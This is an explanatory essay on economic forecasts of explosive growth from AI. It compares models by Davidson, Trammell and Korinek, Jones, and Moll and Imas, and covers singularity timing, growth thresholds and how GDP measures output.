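*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies largely to weak links. But growth can still explode quickly in a model that includes weak links. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model several research sectors in which discoveries in one help research in the others, and their simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

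Their condition for an explosion extends the idea behind γ to a network of sectors. For growth to explode, an advance in one sector must come back larger after passing through the others. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in chips eventually improves software by 2 percent, and a 1 percent improvement in software eventually improves chips by 0.6 percent. A 1 percent advance in chips then returns as 1.2 percent, so growth explodes even though each software improvement produces a smaller improvement in chips.

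Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, with a φ of −2, instead of such a network, so a field where progress comes more easily, such as semiconductors, cannot form a fast feedback loop of its own in their model.

The pace of automation probably matters even more. In the chapter's steady-growth case, automation contributes growth equal to the share of remaining tasks automated each year, divided by 1 − ε. Holding ε at 0.3 keeps the bottlenecks equally tight while the pace varies. The historical rate of 1.7 percent then gives growth of 2.4 percent a year, and the computer industry's 4.2 percent gives 6 percent. A rate of 20 percent would give almost 29 percent, provided machines were plentiful enough.

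Korinek and Charles Jones, who are on opposite sides of this comparison, have since written *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) with colleagues. The paper uses one model for three scenarios that differ in how fast AI advances and how disruptive it is. In the mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows at 15 percent a year.

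Past data are a poor guide to which pace to expect. Jones and Tonetti's rate for private business is an average over seven decades, nearly all of them before AI could write software or do research, and their computer-industry data end in 2017. A forecast of an explosion within six years is weak for a different reason. It assumes that automation will stay fast through the last essential tasks, including the physical ones.

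## How to read a forecast of explosive growth

Two people can predict explosive growth and mean very different things. Before weighing a forecast, a reader needs to know what it measures, which years it covers, what counts as explosive, and what any predicted date of infinite output stands for.

### What counts as explosive?

Some economists use the chapter's definitions, including Trammell and Korinek, who adopted the labels Type I and Type II in the 2023 version of their survey. The September 2025 revision instead uses "hyperbolic" for Type II growth and "double-exponential" for growth whose rate grows exponentially. Double-exponential growth is only one kind of Type I growth. Growth whose rate gains one percentage point every year is also Type I, because the rate rises without bound but output never becomes infinite.

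Other forecasters set a threshold for growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether gross world product, the combined output of all countries, would grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated an 80 percent chance that AI would drive world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year by 2100, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a reason to dismiss such estimates.

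He concluded that it did not, and that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". He argued that for most of the past 10,000 years, technology and population raised each other, as in Michael Kremer's model. That loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children, but AI systems could take the place of the missing people. He also found that many ordinary growth models predict an explosion once machines substitute well enough for workers, which is the mechanism in the chapter's examples. Growth has also sped up before, and he considered 120 years of steady growth too few to rule out another increase.

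The experts in the main survey Davidson found were much more doubtful. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. Davidson gives their view limited weight because they did not specialise in long-run forecasting and nobody had asked them about advanced AI or unlikely outcomes.

An economy can also be heading for a growth explosion while its average growth rate is low. Suppose the Type II economy from the three-path table had started in 2021. Its growth would average only 4 percent a year up to 2100, when it would be growing at about 10 percent. It would fail Davidson's test, yet its output would become infinite in 2121.

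An economy can also pass the threshold without being on either explosive path. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, machines replace all workers, but land and other natural resources keep a fixed 5 percent share of income. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technical progress divided by that share. Technical progress of 1.6 percent a year, which supports 2.4 percent growth when capital earns a third of income, would support constant growth of 32 percent in this model.

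### What does the infinite date mean?

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They called the date Doomsday, but world population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. Teaching material from the Mathematical Association of America derives such a date from the same equation as the simplest Type II model, with people in place of ideas.

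The curve predicted population fairly well for a generation before it failed. On a path of this shape, population doubles whenever the time left until it becomes infinite halves. Starting from 3 billion in 1960, the curve gives 6 billion in 1993, halfway to that date, and 12 billion in 2010, with a quarter of the time left. The actual figures were about 5.6 billion and 7 billion.

Davidson describes a newer curve of the same family with a later date. His colleague David Roodman fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE, and it becomes infinite by 2047. World growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. But the richest countries have grown at a steady rate since then, as one would expect if the population loop had broken, so the curve is weak evidence for the 2047 date unless something restores the loop.

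Readers can use the two types to see under which conditions AI should accelerate growth, and how dramatically. Critics often object that infinite output is physically impossible. In his review of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, Trammell replied that this misses the point, because growing exponentially forever, or even producing the same amount forever, is presumably impossible too. Trammell and Korinek share Sandberg's view that an economy may follow an explosive path only for a while, and they name land and energy as limits that could end it.

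How long rapid growth can last depends on what limits it. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground. If energy use grew as fast as output, an economy growing at 2 percent a year would need all of that sunlight after about 430 years, and an economy growing at 30 percent a year would need it after a little over 30 years.

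### How uncertain is the date?

Even if a Type II model is right, chance can move the date a long way. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied this for AI systems that do all the research on better AI. Without chance, their measure of software quality follows the simplest Type II equation:

Ȧ = cA^(1+x)

Here x is the returns to research effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. r is the first quantity divided by the second, so x is positive when r is above 1.

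Li and colleagues replace this smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random. If each improvement raises quality by a fraction h, the average wait for the next one shrinks by a factor of (1 + h)^−x. The time to infinity is the sum of all the waits. With an average first wait of w, its average is

w / (1 − (1 + h)^−x)

An explosion is provably certain if r is above 1 and provably impossible if r is 1 or less. Chance therefore affects only the timing of an explosion.

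In one of their illustrations, every improvement doubles quality, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and x is 0.39. The average time to infinity is 19 months, but nine in ten simulated histories would end between 10 and 32 months. The relative uncertainty does not shrink as the date approaches, and the time left could easily be half or 1.7 times the expected time at any moment. Somebody who needs a year to prepare and wants a 95 percent chance of being ready has to start while the average doubling still takes at least 5.6 months, so in this illustration it is already too late at the outset, when a doubling takes 4.5 months.

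All of these figures apply only if forecasters know x. If they think x might be barely above zero, the average waiting time becomes infinite even when an explosion is certain, because a few extremely slow cases dominate the average. They should then give a median date instead.

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could tell acceleration from a constant pace. For a 5 percent risk of error in either direction, the observer needs to see roughly

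3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

improvements, where ℓ is x times the natural logarithm of 1 + h. If each improvement raises quality by 5 percent and x is still 0.39, that means about 45 improvements. By then quality is nine times its starting level, and about ten of the 17 months to the explosion have gone. This is also the best case. The observer sees every improvement, knows the initial pace exactly, and knows how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. Li and colleagues stress that the numbers are illustrations and not forecasts of AI development.

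Type II growth in the model becomes Type I if every improvement takes a fixed time, however short, to come into use. Quality then stays finite at every date, but the growth rate still rises without bound, and in the long run it is multiplied by r during each delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, also treats the time needed to go once around the feedback loop as crucial, and concludes that true singularities are harder to get than recent economic models suggest. A Type I path can still be fast. With a delay of one month and r at 1.39, the long-run growth rate would rise about fiftyfold every year.

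### Which years does the forecast cover?

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas answer "probably not". They consider growth of 4 or 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and they make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They are responding to much higher numbers. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

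Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. This makes the differences between the forecasts easier to see:

| Growth per year | Closest forecast | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Past US trend | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | Moll and Imas | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | Amodei, lower figure | 4 times | 17 times |
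| 15% | Amodei, higher figure | 8 times | 66 times |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 51 times | 2,600 times |
| 100% | Douglas | 33,000 times | 1 billion times |

Aschenbrenner and Douglas were each writing about roughly a decade, so the last column only shows what their rates would mean if they continued.

Moll and Imas agree that double-digit growth is possible in theory, and they produce it in a textbook model with ordinary-looking numbers. They argue that in practice, five conditions would all have to hold. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. Firms must invest, and somebody must be able to buy the output. AI must not cause cyber attacks that destroy a lot of value. And automated research must make technology improve explosively.

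The last condition is stricter than necessary. As in the earlier AK example, an economy where machines do every task could grow at 15 percent a year without technical progress if the machines produced output equal to their own value each year. Today's capital produces only about a third of its value each year, so technology would have to improve a good deal first, but the improvement wouldn't have to keep accelerating. The first two conditions are harder to avoid because they are the bottleneck argument in another form.

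Charles Jones's 2026 essay points to an even smaller effect in the near term. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, Jones calculates that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, and with it half of the economy's inputs. Spread over 20 years, that would add less than one percentage point a year to growth, compared with the extra two or three that Moll and Imas's baseline requires.

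The 19 percent figure comes from the formula for workers who stay in their current tasks, with ε set to 0.2. If everyone whose job AI took over could do the remaining work equally well, the same ε would give a gain of about 140 percent, or roughly 6 percentage points a year over 15 years. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on how easily office workers could move into physical jobs.

The blog's headline is more sceptical than the essay. Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, and says that weak links delay the large gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. He differs from Amodei mainly about timing. Moll and Imas also differ mainly about timing, as to a large extent do the two groups whose simulations put an explosion either within six years or many decades away. Evidence on how fast firms adopt AI, how quickly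 they can build machines and how soon robots can do physical work would help to settle these disputes.

People who disagree about the limit disagree about whether something will always remain scarce, and slow growth over the next decade would be little evidence either way. The Type II economy in the three-path table grows at 4 to 5 percent a year between years 50 and 60, four or five decades before its output becomes infinite. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. If they win, they will have been right about the timing, but Davidson could still be right about 2100.

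In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, aspects of governance or "the human touch", will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Otherwise, he expects machines to do everything, and growth could then approach the rate at which machines can copy themselves. He thinks that rate could be enormous, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. Overall, he thinks growth is about as likely as not to peak at more than ten times today's rate. For the world economy, ten times today's rate is close to Davidson's threshold.

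### What does GDP measure?

Growth models usually have a single good, so "output" means both what an economy can make and what statisticians would record. Real economies make many goods, and statisticians calculate real GDP growth with the same spending-weighted average that underlies Baumol's cost disease.

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, uses a two-good example to show how far this average can diverge from what machines can do. At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2 percent a year. Full automation then makes it possible to produce good 2. People value each extra unit of good 1 less than the last, but they value every unit of good 2 equally.

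| Stage | Good 1 | Good 2 | Share of spending on good 1 | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | Grows 2% a year | Does not exist | 100% | 2% |
| Next 14 years | Stays at 1 unit | Rises from 0 to 66 units | Falls to 1/67 | 30% |
| Afterwards | Grows 100% a year | Stays at 66 units | Stays at 1/67 | 1.5% |

In the last stage, output of good 1 doubles every year. Each doubling halves the value of an additional unit, so people keep spending 1/67 of their money on it, and GDP grows by 100/67, or about 1.5, percent a year. Without good 2, GDP would grow by 100 percent a year, but people would be much worse off.

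Jess Riedel, commenting on the post, objected that this is just Baumol's cost disease. He argued that the slowdown comes from people's preferences and the slow growth of good 2, and showed that it also occurs if good 2 was available all along and nobody automates anything. His mathematics is right. Trammell answers that Baumol's argument is about slow progress in goods that already exist. An economy could automate those completely and still keep inventing new goods that start out scarce.

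The example assumes that good 2 stops improving, which is odd in a world where machines do everything. Trammell's 2026 essay gives two reasons why newer goods might improve more slowly: a greater variety of goods spreads research more thinly, and producers have had less practice making the new ones. Both are plausible, but neither shows that the effect would be strong enough to offset an explosion.

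A more extreme model in the same essay has an endless series of goods, each of which has a Type II explosion, becoming free and unlimited at its own date. Spending moves to newer goods as older ones become abundant, and a good's share of spending reaches zero just as its growth rate becomes infinite. GDP growth weights each good's growth rate by its share of spending. These weighted rates follow the same pattern at every date across the goods people still pay for, so GDP growth is constant. GDP in Trammell's version grows at 400 percent a year only because of the units he chose. If the goods became free 200 times more slowly, it would grow at a steady 2 percent. He compares the process to books. Anyone can have unlimited digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, and readers spend their money on new books.

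In the 2025 post, Trammell still thought it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10 percent a year. Riedel also expects rapid growth, because he thinks some people will always want things that have no upper limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

For some questions, GDP is the wrong thing to forecast. Trammell suggests using energy use to measure how fast an economy is consuming its available resources, and a combination of interest rates and the value people place on staying alive to measure how well off they are becoming. Moll and Imas's bet is only about GDP, so in an economy like the two-good example, they could win it even if the output of everything that exists today doubled every year.
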